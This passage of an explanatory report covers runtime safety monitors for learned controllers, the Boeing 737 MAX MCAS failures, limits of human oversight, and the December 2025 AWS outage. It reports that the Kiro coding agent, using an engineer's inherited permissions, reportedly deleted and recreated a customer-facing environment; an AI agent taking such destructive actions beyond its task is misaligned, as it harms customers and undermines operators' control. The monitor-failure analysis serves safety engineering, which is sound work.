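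The pendulum's monitor omits the prediction in step 3 of the cycle and tests only the current state, so in principle a single bad command could push the pole beyond recovery before the monitor reacts. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires the prediction, but they left it out because time and computing resources were tight. They argue that the ellipsoid is much smaller than the real recoverable set, and they report that the problem never occurred in their experiments. They also simulated the backup from states along the ellipsoid's edge, with the pendulum's properties varied by 5%, and it never failed. This is good evidence for a laboratory pendulum, but weaker than the proof that Simplex is meant to provide.

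The second machine is a four-wheeled rover that drove through about 20 m of corridor with two turns. Its network steers using distances that a LiDAR sensor measures with laser pulses. A camera detects the code that marks the finish. The monitor and the backup use only the LiDAR, because distances estimated from camera images are less accurate and depend on the lighting.

The monitor uses three zones around the rover instead of calculating a recoverable set. An obstacle in the outer zone limits the speed to 1.5 m/s, and one in the middle zone limits it to 1 m/s. An obstacle in the inner zone stops the rover, and a person must confirm the stop before the network can drive again.

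A cardboard box thrown in front of the rover triggered a stop within 100 ms, the time between two LiDAR readings. In another test, a simulated attacker doubled the network's speed commands. The rover began to weave and came closer to the walls, but the zones reduced its speed and it finished the course. Nesti and colleagues describe individual runs, so their results show that the mechanism works but do not give a failure rate.

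Nesti and colleagues set the zones by experiment because the wheels slid on the smooth floor, which made the braking distance hard to calculate. Zheng and colleagues warn that a threshold found by testing is not a formal guarantee. The rover's side zones were also smaller than a cautious design would use, because larger ones would have caused many unnecessary stops in a corridor only 2 m wide. Nesti and colleagues justify the smaller zones by the network's normal top speed of 1 m/s, but the simulated attack removed that limit.

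### Using AI outputs in the safety layer

A road vehicle must detect what is around it before it can determine whether its state is recoverable. In an earlier design called Perception Simplex, a neural network drives while a separate safety layer checks for obstacles that the network has missed. The safety layer applies a conventional geometric method to LiDAR data. This method is certain to detect an obstacle at distance *x* if its height is at least *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the settings. Engineers can use this rule to calculate the highest speed at which the vehicle can always stop in time.

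The safety layer cannot detect lane markings, however, so it may stop the vehicle for something harmless in the next lane. The neural network detects lanes, but safety standards generally keep such unverified outputs out of the safety layer. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), including Sha, worked out when an exception is acceptable.

Bansal and colleagues decide what the safety layer may use by considering how faults spread. The layer is meant to catch failures of the network's obstacle detection. It may use another output, such as the lane markings, if neither is computed from the other. It may not use anything that feeds into the obstacle detection, such as a step that cleans up the sensor data, because one fault there could make both the network and the safety layer miss an obstacle. They also exclude outputs computed from the obstacle detection, which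 would create a loop that their analysis does not cover.

With this rule, the protection against a missed obstacle is the same as before if the lane detection is right. If lane detection and obstacle detection both fail, the new design is at best as safe as the old one. As an invented example, suppose a lane fault alone causes an accident 50% of the time, a missed obstacle causes one 80% of the time if nothing intervenes, and a lane fault misleads the safety layer 50% of the time. The probability of an accident when both fail is then 90% without a safety layer, 50% with the old one and 70% with the new one.

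How often both outputs fail together therefore matters, and the definition of independence does not determine it. In the tested system, one neural network produces both outputs from the same cameras and LiDAR, so glare or heavy rain could spoil both at once. This would be a common-mode failure of the kind Avižienis and colleagues describe. Bansal and colleagues reply that a vehicle with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway, since it may drift into oncoming traffic, and they compare the assumption to relying on working brakes. This is a fair defence of the guarantee as they state it, but the extra risk from joint failures remains.

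They tested the design in a driving simulator with parked obstacles and no traffic. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the network's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. Each system drove each scenario ten times.

| System | Collisions, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle near the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 10 of 10 runs | 10 of 10 |
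| Perception Simplex | none | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | none | 7 of 10 |

With lane information, the new safety layer usually did no more than release the accelerator when the obstacle was in the next lane. Its completed runs took about 15 s on average, compared with 10.5 s for the unprotected network. When the obstacle was in the vehicle's own lane, neither protected system completed the route, because the test ended once the vehicle stopped.

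Before overriding a command, the safety layer can also report the obstacle to the driving software and request a new plan, which it then checks. In a different simulator, the vehicle completed its route in 29 of 39 runs with this feature, because the planning software sometimes changed lanes early enough to avoid an emergency stop. The network in the main experiment could not accept such reports, so no vehicle has used both features.

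All of these results assume working sensors, correct lane detection and stationary obstacles. The guarantee also holds for obstacles moving away, which covers much motorway driving but not a pedestrian stepping into the road.

### Cooling data centres

Google used a similar division of work on an industrial scale years before these experiments. The pumps, chillers and cooling towers that cool its data centres have many settings that affect one another. From 2016, an AI system recommended settings, and operators decided whether to apply them. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, published by Google and its sister company DeepMind in August 2018, described a version that applied the settings itself.

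Every five minutes, the system took readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. The system discarded combinations whose effects it could not predict with enough confidence and those that violated the operators' safety constraints. It then chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use.

The AI ran in the cloud and sent its instructions to the data centre's own control system, which checked them against a second set of constraints before carrying them out. If the AI failed these checks or lost its connection, the local system returned to the rules that had run the cooling before. Operators could also end AI control at any time. Google limited the AI to a narrower range of settings than the equipment allowed, giving up some savings for reliability.

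According to Google, the system saved 12% of cooling energy at first and about 30% after some months, as it collected more data. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Luo, Paduraru and colleagues at Google and DeepMind reported on trials they ran with the building-equipment company Trane in two other facilities. In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards which actions work best. The trials saved about 9% and 13%. Savings depend on how well the ordinary rules ran each building beforehand, so the lower figures do not mean the later system was worse.

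Both accounts are now old, and other companies have since tried the idea. Meta reported in 2024, in *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization*, that a controller trained in simulation had cut fan energy by about 20% and water use by about 4% in a pilot. All of these figures come from the companies themselves.

This design suits cooling better than most other tasks. A large building warms up slowly, so five minutes between decisions is acceptable, whereas the pendulum needs a new command every 4 ms. The backup controller already existed, and although nobody had mathematically proved it correct, operators had years of experience with it.

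### When the monitor's information or model is wrong

A Simplex guarantee applies to the state the monitor calculates, which may differ from the real one. If the rover's LiDAR misses a glass door, both the monitor and the backup will treat the path as clear. Bansal and colleagues assume that sensors never fail and leave sensor faults to other methods. Zheng and colleagues add that a monitor can detect a violation only if it can observe the relevant state.

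Engineers can partly address this problem by basing the monitor's calculations on the worst state that fits the data, as in the step from 50 m to 70 m. They can also compare independent sensors and restrict the automation when the readings disagree, as Boeing did in its redesign of the 737 MAX. These measures work when the error has a known limit or can be detected. They do not help if every available sensor gives the same plausible but false value.

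The monitor's model of the machine can also be wrong, and Jäger and colleagues (2026) measured the consequences. Their wheeled robot had to stay within 1 m of a planned path, as a delivery robot must on a pavement. They created a fault by reversing the main controller's steering commands. In simulations that used the same equations as the monitor, predicting one 0.05 s cycle ahead was enough to keep the robot within the limit, and it never strayed more than 0.98 m from the path in 4,000 runs.

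They then repeated the experiment with the real robot on circular paths. The table shows the combined results for three backup arrangements and three circle sizes.

| How far ahead the monitor predicted | Times the backup took over | Times the robot broke the 1 m limit | Largest distance from the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cycle (0.05 s) | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 5 cycles (0.25 s) | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
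| 10 cycles (0.5 s) | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 15 cycles (0.75 s) | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

The equations left out wheel slip and the delay before the motors respond, so by the time the monitor predicted trouble, the real robot could no longer recover. Predicting further ahead solved the problem in these tests, but Jäger and colleagues found how many cycles ahead to predict by trial and error, so this part of the safety case is again empirical. If the 70 takeovers are treated as independent, a failure rate as high as about 4% is still consistent with seeing no violations. Jäger and colleagues want to include slip and delays in the mathematical analysis to remove the need for trial and error.

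In three runs on a real urban route, with a neural network as the main controller and a prediction horizon of 12 cycles, the robot stayed within 0.42 m of its path. The backup controller took over about once per run, for roughly a second at most. In the circular tests, the monitor's calculations took 0.03 ms on average and 4.1 ms at worst, out of the 50 ms available, so the protection uses little computing time.

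### When stopping is not safe

A rover in an empty corridor can stop and wait, but other machines cannot safely do the same. The pendulum falls over if its motor stops, an aeroplane has to keep flying, and computers overheat if their cooling stops. A car that stops in a fast lane may be hit from behind.

Simplex can work without a resting state, as long as the backup can keep the machine safe from wherever it takes over. This may require active control for an indefinite time. The pendulum's backup balances the pole, and Google's ordinary rules keep the pumps running. Zheng and colleagues mention hovering as a backup for drones, but hovering drains the battery, so the recoverable set shrinks over time and also depends on the distance to a landing place. Where engineers cannot find a backup that works for long enough, Simplex cannot guarantee safety, and they have to keep the learned controller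 out of those situations.

How quickly the backup restores safety can also matter. In *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, Adhikary and Dey (2026) criticise earlier methods for guaranteeing that a machine will eventually recover, but not by when. Their method takes a deadline as an input and designs the backup to meet it. It applies to machines whose behaviour is approximately linear around a normal operating point, which excludes many extreme situations.

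For software agents, whose limits are permissions rather than distances, stopping may also leave a half-finished change behind.

### The price of caution

Engineers rarely know the exact recoverable set, so they use a smaller one that they can verify. As a result, the monitor takes over in many situations that the learned controller would have handled well. Perception Simplex, for example, completed only one of ten routes past a harmless obstacle. These interventions lose the performance that the learned controller was meant to provide, and they give operators a motive to loosen the limits, as the rover's narrow side zones illustrate.

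Part of this loss is avoidable. The method of Adhikary and Dey searches for the backup with the largest verified region. Jäger and colleagues divide the possible curves of the path into groups and calculate a recoverable set for each group. They do most of the heavy calculation in advance, which took about 100 minutes on their laptop for each backup setting. While the robot drives, the monitor uses only the sets that match the path ahead, so a robot on a gentle bend does not have to obey limits meant for a sharp turn in the opposite direction.

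They also gave the robot two backups, a slower one that can recover from more states and a faster one that recovers more quickly. In simulation, the main controller could stray 0.44 m from the path on average before a backup took over, compared with 0.41 m and 0.39 m with each backup alone. The gain was small, and a larger permitted region leaves less room for errors in the model. On the real robot, all three violations with a prediction of ten cycles occurred when both backups were available, and Jäger and colleagues trace them to switches to the faster backup during a recovery.

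### Switching back and forth

If the backup returned control as soon as the machine re-entered the recoverable set, the learned controller might push it straight out again. Rapid switching wears out motors, and it can make a machine unstable even if each controller would keep it stable on its own.

The usual remedy is to set a different threshold for switching in each direction, as a thermostat may turn the heating on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C. The pendulum's thresholds of 1 and 0.1 work this way. Jäger and colleagues' 2025 design instead keeps the backup in control for a minimum time, long enough for the machine to settle. The rover's inner zone requires a person's confirmation, which prevents rapid switching but leaves the rover standing still until somebody responds.

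These measures slow the switching but do not remove its cause. If the learned controller has a persistent fault, it will drive the machine to the limit after every recovery. The monitor can count the takeovers and, after a set number, leave the backup in control until an engineer finds out why they keep happening.

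## The Boeing 737 MAX: one faulty sensor, repeated commands and little time

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), the software behind the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, was conventional software that followed fixed rules, not AI. The case is still useful for judging AI because official investigators documented in unusual detail how much authority MCAS had, which sensor it relied on and how far its safety depended on the pilots stepping in.

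Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. Indonesia's investigators published their findings in KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) and, according to Euronews (2019), blamed a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems. The Ethiopian report is EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022). Much of what the public knows about the system's development comes from the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote it in a harsh tone, but it quotes Boeing's emails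 and test records at length.

### How one false reading led to a dive

The MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, and in some conditions they tend to push the nose up. Boeing added MCAS to counteract this by adjusting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots call its setting the trim. If the trim is wrong, they have to keep pulling or pushing the control column to hold the aircraft level.

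MCAS responded to the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle is too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. A small vane on each side of the nose measures the angle, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, which the US National Transportation Safety Board issued in September 2019, describes what followed on both flights:

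1. The left vane gave a false high reading. It was about 20° above the right one on the Lion Air flight and 59° above it on the Ethiopian flight.
2. The pilots retracted the flaps and were flying without the autopilot, which were the conditions for MCAS to become active.
3. MCAS moved the stabiliser towards nose-down for nine or ten seconds.
4. The pilots moved it back with electric switches on their control columns.
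5. Five seconds after they released the switches, the reading was still high, and MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

MCAS repeated its command only if the pilots had used their trim switches since the previous one. Pressing the switches was the most natural way to resist the system, but even a brief press reset it and allowed another full movement.

On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times in the last six minutes. The crew countered each command, but not fully towards the end. The House committee counts four activations on the Ethiopian flight, one of which had no effect because the crew had already disconnected the stabiliser's motor.

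A Boeing engineer asked in December 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. When another engineer asked in June 2016 what would happen if a reading was faulty, a colleague answered that MCAS would shut down immediately, but it had no check that would make it do so.

### A limit on each command does not limit their sum

Boeing originally allowed MCAS to move the stabiliser by at most 0.6° per activation. In March 2016, a year before certification, it raised the limit to 2.5° to improve the aircraft's handling near a stall at lower speeds.

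The stabiliser can travel about 17°, but most of that range is on the nose-up side. According to Ethiopia's preliminary accident report of April 2019, the first activation moved the trim from 4.6 to 2.1 units. One unit is one degree, and the nose-down end of the scale is close to zero. MCAS used more than half of the remaining nose-down travel in nine seconds, and a second uncorrected activation would have used the rest. With the original limit of 0.6° per activation, it would have taken eight activations to use all of that travel.

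Pilots usually reverse part of each movement. The table shows how many activations it takes to use up 4.6° of travel if they trim back the same amount after each one.

| Pilots' correction after each 2.5° movement | Activation that reaches the limit |
|---|---|
| None (a brief press of the switch) | 2nd |
| 1.5° | 4th |
| 2.0° | 6th |
| 2.4° | 22nd |
| 2.5° | never |

This calculation is simplified, and an aircraft can become uncontrollable before the stabiliser reaches its limit. The House committee cites a simulator test by the Indonesian investigators in which the column became too heavy to move after two uncorrected activations.

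Twenty full activations would add up to 50°, more than ten times the travel available. Only the pilots' corrections kept the total below the limit, and each correction had to be almost complete. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activation during development and judged it no worse than a single activation. As the last row of the table shows, this is true only if the pilots restore the trim completely after every activation.

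If each command can change something by at most *L*, then *n* commands can change it by up to *nL*. A limit on authority must therefore cover the running total as well as each step, and designers have to decide what resets that total. An AI agent that may issue refunds of up to €100 without approval can pay out €50,000 in 500 refunds, or split one refund of €1,000 into ten. At the waterworks, a cap on how fast the dose may change needs a maximum dose alongside it, because many small increases can add up to a dangerous dose.

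Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for its KC-46 military tanker. That version could move the stabiliser only once per activation and with less power, it used at least two sensors, and pilots could switch it off by pulling back on the column.

### Four seconds in theory

Boeing assumed that pilots would treat an unwanted activation as a runaway stabiliser, a known fault in which the motor keeps turning. The standard remedy is to disconnect the motor with two cutout switches and then trim by hand with a wheel. US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance presumed that pilots would recognise the fault and complete the procedure within four seconds. An international panel of aviation authorities later looked for studies supporting the guidance on reaction times and found none.

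Boeing's own testing had given it reason to doubt the assumed reaction time. In a simulator exercise in 2012, one pilot reacted to a runaway stabiliser in about four seconds, with help from a colleague. Another took more than ten seconds, longer than the assumed time, and found the outcome "catastrophic". Two pilots are too few to show how common slow reactions are. Boeing repeated the result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no sign that anyone passed it on to the FAA. The chief project engineer who approved MCAS told the committee's staff that he had not known about this test, that MCAS relied on a single sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

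The assumption about pilots also influenced the hardware. Because Boeing expected pilots to respond promptly, it classified an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major" rather than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". Under that classification, Boeing did not have to give MCAS a second sensor. It thus omitted a technical safeguard because of an untested assumption, and pilots had to compensate.

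On the Ethiopian flight, the captain pulled on the column during the first activation with a force that French investigators at BEA put at more than 90 pounds (about 40 kg). He began to correct the trim about 12 seconds after the activation started. By 43 seconds, the crew must have used the cutout switches, because the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives records another nose-down command at that point that did not move the stabiliser. The switches were the right remedy, but the crew took much longer than four seconds to use them.

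### Alarms for everything except the cause

The false reading affected the cockpit instruments as well as MCAS. The aircraft's computers use the angle of attack to correct airspeed and altitude, so the captain's instruments disagreed with the first officer's. The stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started just after take-off and kept going. Alerts for disagreeing speed and altitude followed. The Ethiopian crew also received a master caution light and a spoken warning, "Don't sink".

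Some of these alerts had their own checklists. The stabiliser also moved differently from a textbook runaway, because it stopped whenever the pilots used their switches and started again five seconds later. The crews had to find the single cause of alarms that seemed to have several, while flying close to the ground and pulling on a heavy column.

The NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests left out this difficulty. Testers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would but did not simulate the sensor failure that would set off the other alarms, so the pilots had only one fault to explain. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert a failure can trigger when they assume pilots will respond promptly, and that the FAA develop ways to test such assumptions. It also called for displays that show pilots which action is most urgent. Tests of an AI handover need the same care, because a reviewer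 who expects one prepared error may perform far better than an operator facing a screen full of alerts at 03:00.

Too many alarms can also distract a crew from something important that triggers no alarm. According to the Aviation Safety Network, the Ethiopian crew probably did not notice amid the noise and workload that the engines were still at take-off thrust. The aircraft kept accelerating, and SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* describes how opposing MCAS became harder and finally impossible.

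Pilots had no light that identified MCAS as the source. In 2012 Boeing had planned an indicator for one type of MCAS failure, but it later dropped the plan. A 2014 internal email described the effect of a warning: "With annunciation, failure is minor. Without annunciation, failure is major." On the day Boeing's managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS, the company asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the flight manual. The FAA agreed, so most pilots learned of the system only after the Lion Air crash.

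### The crew that landed safely

The evening before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor. They had the same shaking column and disagreeing instruments, and MCAS pushed the nose down several times. The captain turned off the trim motor with the cutout switches, but the problem returned almost at once when he turned it back on. He turned it off again, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

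This flight is evidence that human oversight can work even when the crew has never heard of the failing system, but it is weak evidence for relying on that oversight. The crew had several activations in which to notice the pattern. Bloomberg also reported in March 2019 that an off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat had helped them find the cause, and an operator cannot count on having an extra expert there.

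The captain reported the speed, altitude and control-feel alerts to an engineer, but the KNKT report found that the written entry was incomplete and that nobody corrected the underlying defect. The next crew took over the aircraft without knowing how the previous crew had kept it from crashing. An operator who rescues an AI system can easily cause the same problem by restarting it and recording only the symptoms. The log will then show a successful recovery even though the fault is still there.

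By the time of the Ethiopian crash, Boeing and regulators had told airlines about MCAS and the cutout switches. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* notes that pilots received instructions but no formal training. The crew used the switches, but the aircraft was already badly out of trim and flying too fast for the written fallback to work. According to the preliminary report, the first officer tried to trim by hand and said it was not working. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder shows two brief electric trim commands, which means the motor had power again. Five seconds later, MCAS activated and the aircraft began its final dive.

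Investigators still disagree about how much the crew contributed. The Ethiopian report, as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, names the repeated MCAS commands as the most probable cause. The NTSB holds that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures of the time. It later called the Ethiopian criticism of missing documentation misleading, because airlines had received the information four months before the crash. The French investigators (BEA, 2023) agree about MCAS but want a fuller analysis of the crew's performance before it activated. These positions are partly compatible, since recovery may have been possible in theory and it was still a mistake to make the aircraft's safety depend on it.

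### What Boeing changed

Boeing described its redesign of MCAS when the Indonesian report appeared in 2019. The FAA allowed the aircraft to fly again in November 2020 and required simulator training.

| As delivered | After the redesign | Property it strengthens |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor per flight | MCAS works only if both sensors agree | Observability: the system can detect that its data are unreliable |
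| Repeated activation after each pilot correction | One activation per false high reading | Bounded authority: the total has a limit |
| Commands could add up to more than the column could counter | Pilots can always overcome MCAS with the column | Fallback: a person can still take over |
| No mention in the manual | New manuals and training | Fallback: the person knows how to take over |

If the two sensors disagree, the software cannot determine which one is right, so it has to stop MCAS altogether. This is acceptable because the aircraft can fly without MCAS. A process that cannot run without its learned controller would need a third sensor or a backup controller, as in runtime assurance.

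The changes also reinforce one another. If both sensors gave the same false reading, MCAS could still activate, but only once, and the pilots would be strong enough to counter it. The original protections did not reinforce one another, because they all depended on the crew responding quickly and correctly.

The software changes did little for auditability, which requires clear records of both what a system did and why someone considered it safe. The flight recorders already let investigators reconstruct both flights almost second by second, but the approval process was much harder to follow. A draft FAA review after the Lion Air crash concluded that an independent reviewer could not have understood the full function of MCAS from Boeing's safety assessment.

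### Can people be the fallback for AI?

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in 1983 in *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. But people lose skills they rarely use, and they cannot watch closely for long when almost nothing happens. When they take over, they must first build up the sense of the process's current state that they would already have if they had been controlling it. They must also handle the situations the designers could not solve. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training.

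Her argument applies only partly to the MAX, whose pilots were flying by hand and had no chance to get bored. It applies better to AI supervision, where a person may approve hundreds of good outputs before a bad one appears.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how quickly drivers take over from automation. The average was about 2.7 seconds, though averages in individual conditions ranged from under one second to almost twenty. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent, when they were not holding a device or looking at something else, and when they had already experienced a takeover during the experiment. In the simulator study *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013), drivers given five seconds' warning instead of seven decided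 more quickly, but their reactions were generally worse.

In the braking example from the previous section, the automatic backup needed 50 m to stop the vehicle. An average driver in these studies would need about 94 m, and one who takes ten seconds to respond would need 240 m. A person can serve as the fallback only if the system stays recoverable for longer than a slow response takes. If designers allow only for the average response time, about half of people will respond too late.

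More time does not remove automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in the use of AI, 75 minutes to work through six written cases. One group could consult correct advice from a language model. The other could consult advice that contained errors the researchers had inserted in three cases. Average diagnostic scores were 84.9% with correct advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only on those three cases, the loss on them was about twice as large.

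These doctors had more than twelve minutes per case and had learned that language models make mistakes. The trial shows that time and warnings are not enough to neutralise bad advice. But it had no group without AI, so it does not show that the doctors would have done better alone, and part of the difference may reflect how much the correct advice helped.

Experience offers only partial protection against wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the least and most experienced groups both gave the right assessment in about 80% of cases. When it was wrong, the least experienced group was right in about 20% of cases and the most experienced in about 46%.

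Such experience may also fade once AI takes over part of the work, as Bainbridge expected. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. Among 1,443 patients examined without AI, the share in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% before the introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so changes in patients or workload may explain some of the decline. If the effect is real, routine use of AI weakens the skills of the doctors a hospital relies on as a backup.

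### When oversight helps

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own. The combination beat both mainly where people had outperformed the AI to begin with. This suggests that oversight helps most when the reviewer can do the task independently, and that a reviewer who cannot judge the output adds little beyond formal approval.

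Reviewers also need evidence they can check. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* cites research showing that an AI system's explanations do not reliably prevent people from accepting wrong advice. It recommends that reviewers see the sources behind a claim and write their reasons in their own words before approving an important action. Experimental evidence in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) supports making people think first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that interfaces which required some thought before users accepted the advice, for example by asking for their own decision first, reduced overreliance compared with showing explanations. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so an operator who chooses an interface by user satisfaction may choose a less effective one.

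Practice has to include the handover, with missing data and competing alarms, because people who only see the system working learn when to trust it but not how to work without it. Hospitals could also schedule regular work without AI to maintain that skill, even though the work would be somewhat slower or less accurate.

People who are allowed to refuse an automated action must also be able to stop it in practice. MAX pilots were always allowed to override MCAS, but their trim switches reset it and the hand wheel became too hard to turn. A reviewer of AI decisions is in a similar position if rejecting an output takes ten minutes of paperwork and accepting it takes one click, or if the system resubmits a rejected request five seconds later. A refusal should stop the action until somebody has found out why the refusal was necessary.

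When a person cannot meet these conditions in the time available, the automation has to reach a safe state on its own. The redesigned MCAS does this by staying off when its sensors disagree, so the pilots can keep flying without having to diagnose anything in the first four seconds.

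## The AWS outage of December 2025: an AI agent with an engineer's permissions

Unlike MCAS, which could move one part of an aircraft, an AI agent that works on software can often do whatever the engineer using it can do, including deleting the system it is supposed to repair. In December 2025, Cost Explorer stopped working in one region of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Customers use Cost Explorer to see what they spend on AWS. The Financial Times reported that Kiro, a coding agent Amazon had launched five months earlier, had deleted the system. Amazon blames the way someone had set the permissions.

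The outage was minor. Amazon says that computing, storage and databases kept working and that no customer asked about the interruption. But AI agents often have an engineer's permissions, and an agent with broader permissions could make a hospital's records unavailable.

### Reported and confirmed facts

The Financial Times published its report late on 19 February 2026, and Amazon disputed it the next day, according to TechTarget. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, including four for the December outage. The table compares their account, as summarised in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, with Amazon's statements.

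| Question | Sources of the Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What failed? | A system that customers use | Cost Explorer, in one region in mainland China |
| For how long? | 13 hours | "Brief", without a figure |
| What did Kiro do? | It decided to "delete and recreate the environment" | No description; the involvement of AI tools was "a coincidence" |
| What was Kiro able to do? | Whatever its operator could do | The engineer had "broader permissions than expected" |
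| Who had to approve the change? | No second person | By default, Kiro asks its user before it acts |
| Was there another outage? | Yes, involving the AI tool Amazon Q Developer | Not at AWS |

Amazon and the Financial Times agree that the interruption happened, that an AI tool played some part and that the permissions were too broad. The reported 13-hour duration and the deletion come from the newspaper's sources, and Amazon's published reply does not mention either. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, adds that Kiro used CloudFormation, an AWS tool that builds an environment from a template, to delete the old environment and replace it. He writes about AWS for a living and may well be right, but he names no source for this.

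A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that there had been at least two outages, both "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". After GeekWire published *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*, a spokesperson told the site that the other event had happened elsewhere within Amazon. The dispute over the second outage is therefore about where it happened, and none of these statements describes what the AI tool did.

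### What each explanation accounts for

Amazon attributed the outage to "user error, not AI error", which explains why a deletion could succeed. If the engineer's role had lacked permission to delete the environment, AWS would have refused the request, regardless of why Kiro made it. Amazon is also right that a person or an ordinary script could have done the same damage with the same role.

But an overly broad permission does no harm until somebody uses it. Amazon does not explain why anything tried to delete a working service, but the newspaper's sources do. Deleting and rebuilding is a normal way to repair a test environment, because a template can recreate it within minutes. In production, the environment that customers use, the service is down until the rebuild finishes. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) lists confusing the two kinds of environment as a typical mistake of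 AI agents. It is not publicly known whether Kiro made this mistake.

The sources' account is also incomplete, because an agent that tries to delete something without the necessary permission only gets an error message. The two explanations are compatible, since the agent chose a harmful action and the access controls allowed it. Preventing either would have prevented the outage, but an operator can set only the permissions in advance.

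Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that AI tools make more mistakes than people. Even if that is true, an agent can issue commands much faster than a colleague can read them, so people have less opportunity to catch a mistake. The term "user error" also doesn't fit a misconfigured role well, because the person who ran Kiro may not have defined the role.

Amazon's remedies included staff training and mandatory peer review for access to production. The Decoder finds these hard to reconcile with the claim of simple user error. That is only partly fair, because companies also add safeguards after human mistakes. However, peer review adds a person who might object to a bad decision, while leaving the role's permissions as broad as before. This suggests that Amazon saw more to correct than one wrong setting.

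A similar argument followed in March 2026 over outages of Amazon's shopping site. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document prepared for a meeting first named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but that the reference was removed before the meeting. Amazon replied publicly that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that its systems had let a user error spread further than it should have. According to Quinn, an engineer in that case followed wrong advice that an AI tool had taken from outdated internal documents. The AI changed nothing itself, but the outage would probably not have happened without it. If an incident record has a single field for the cause, whoever fills it in has to choose between "AI" and "user error". A record that lists the proposed action, the person who approved it and the permission that allowed it avoids that choice.

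### How an agent inherits a user's credentials

An agent usually gets its authority without anybody deciding how much it should have:

1. An engineer signs in to the cloud and receives temporary credentials, a kind of digital key, for a role such as "billing administrator".
2. The credentials stay on the engineer's computer, where command-line programs can find them.
3. The engineer starts the agent on the same computer, and it finds them too.
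4. The agent sends a command with these credentials. The cloud checks whether the role allows the command and, if so, carries it out.

In the last step, the cloud identifies the caller only by role, so it cannot distinguish a command typed by a person from one generated by a model. The Financial Times describes the AI tools at AWS similarly, as an extension of the operator with the same permissions.

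Engineers have broad permissions because their work varies. Someone who corrects a currency symbol today may have to move a database tomorrow, and the employer relies on that person to use only the permissions each task needs. An agent that inherits the engineer's permissions to correct the symbol can also move the database. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents often take different paths through the same task, so a long record of harmless runs is weak evidence that an agent will never use the extra permissions. Sharing credentials also makes the audit trail attribute the agent's actions to the engineer.

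### Why a confirmation prompt is not a limit

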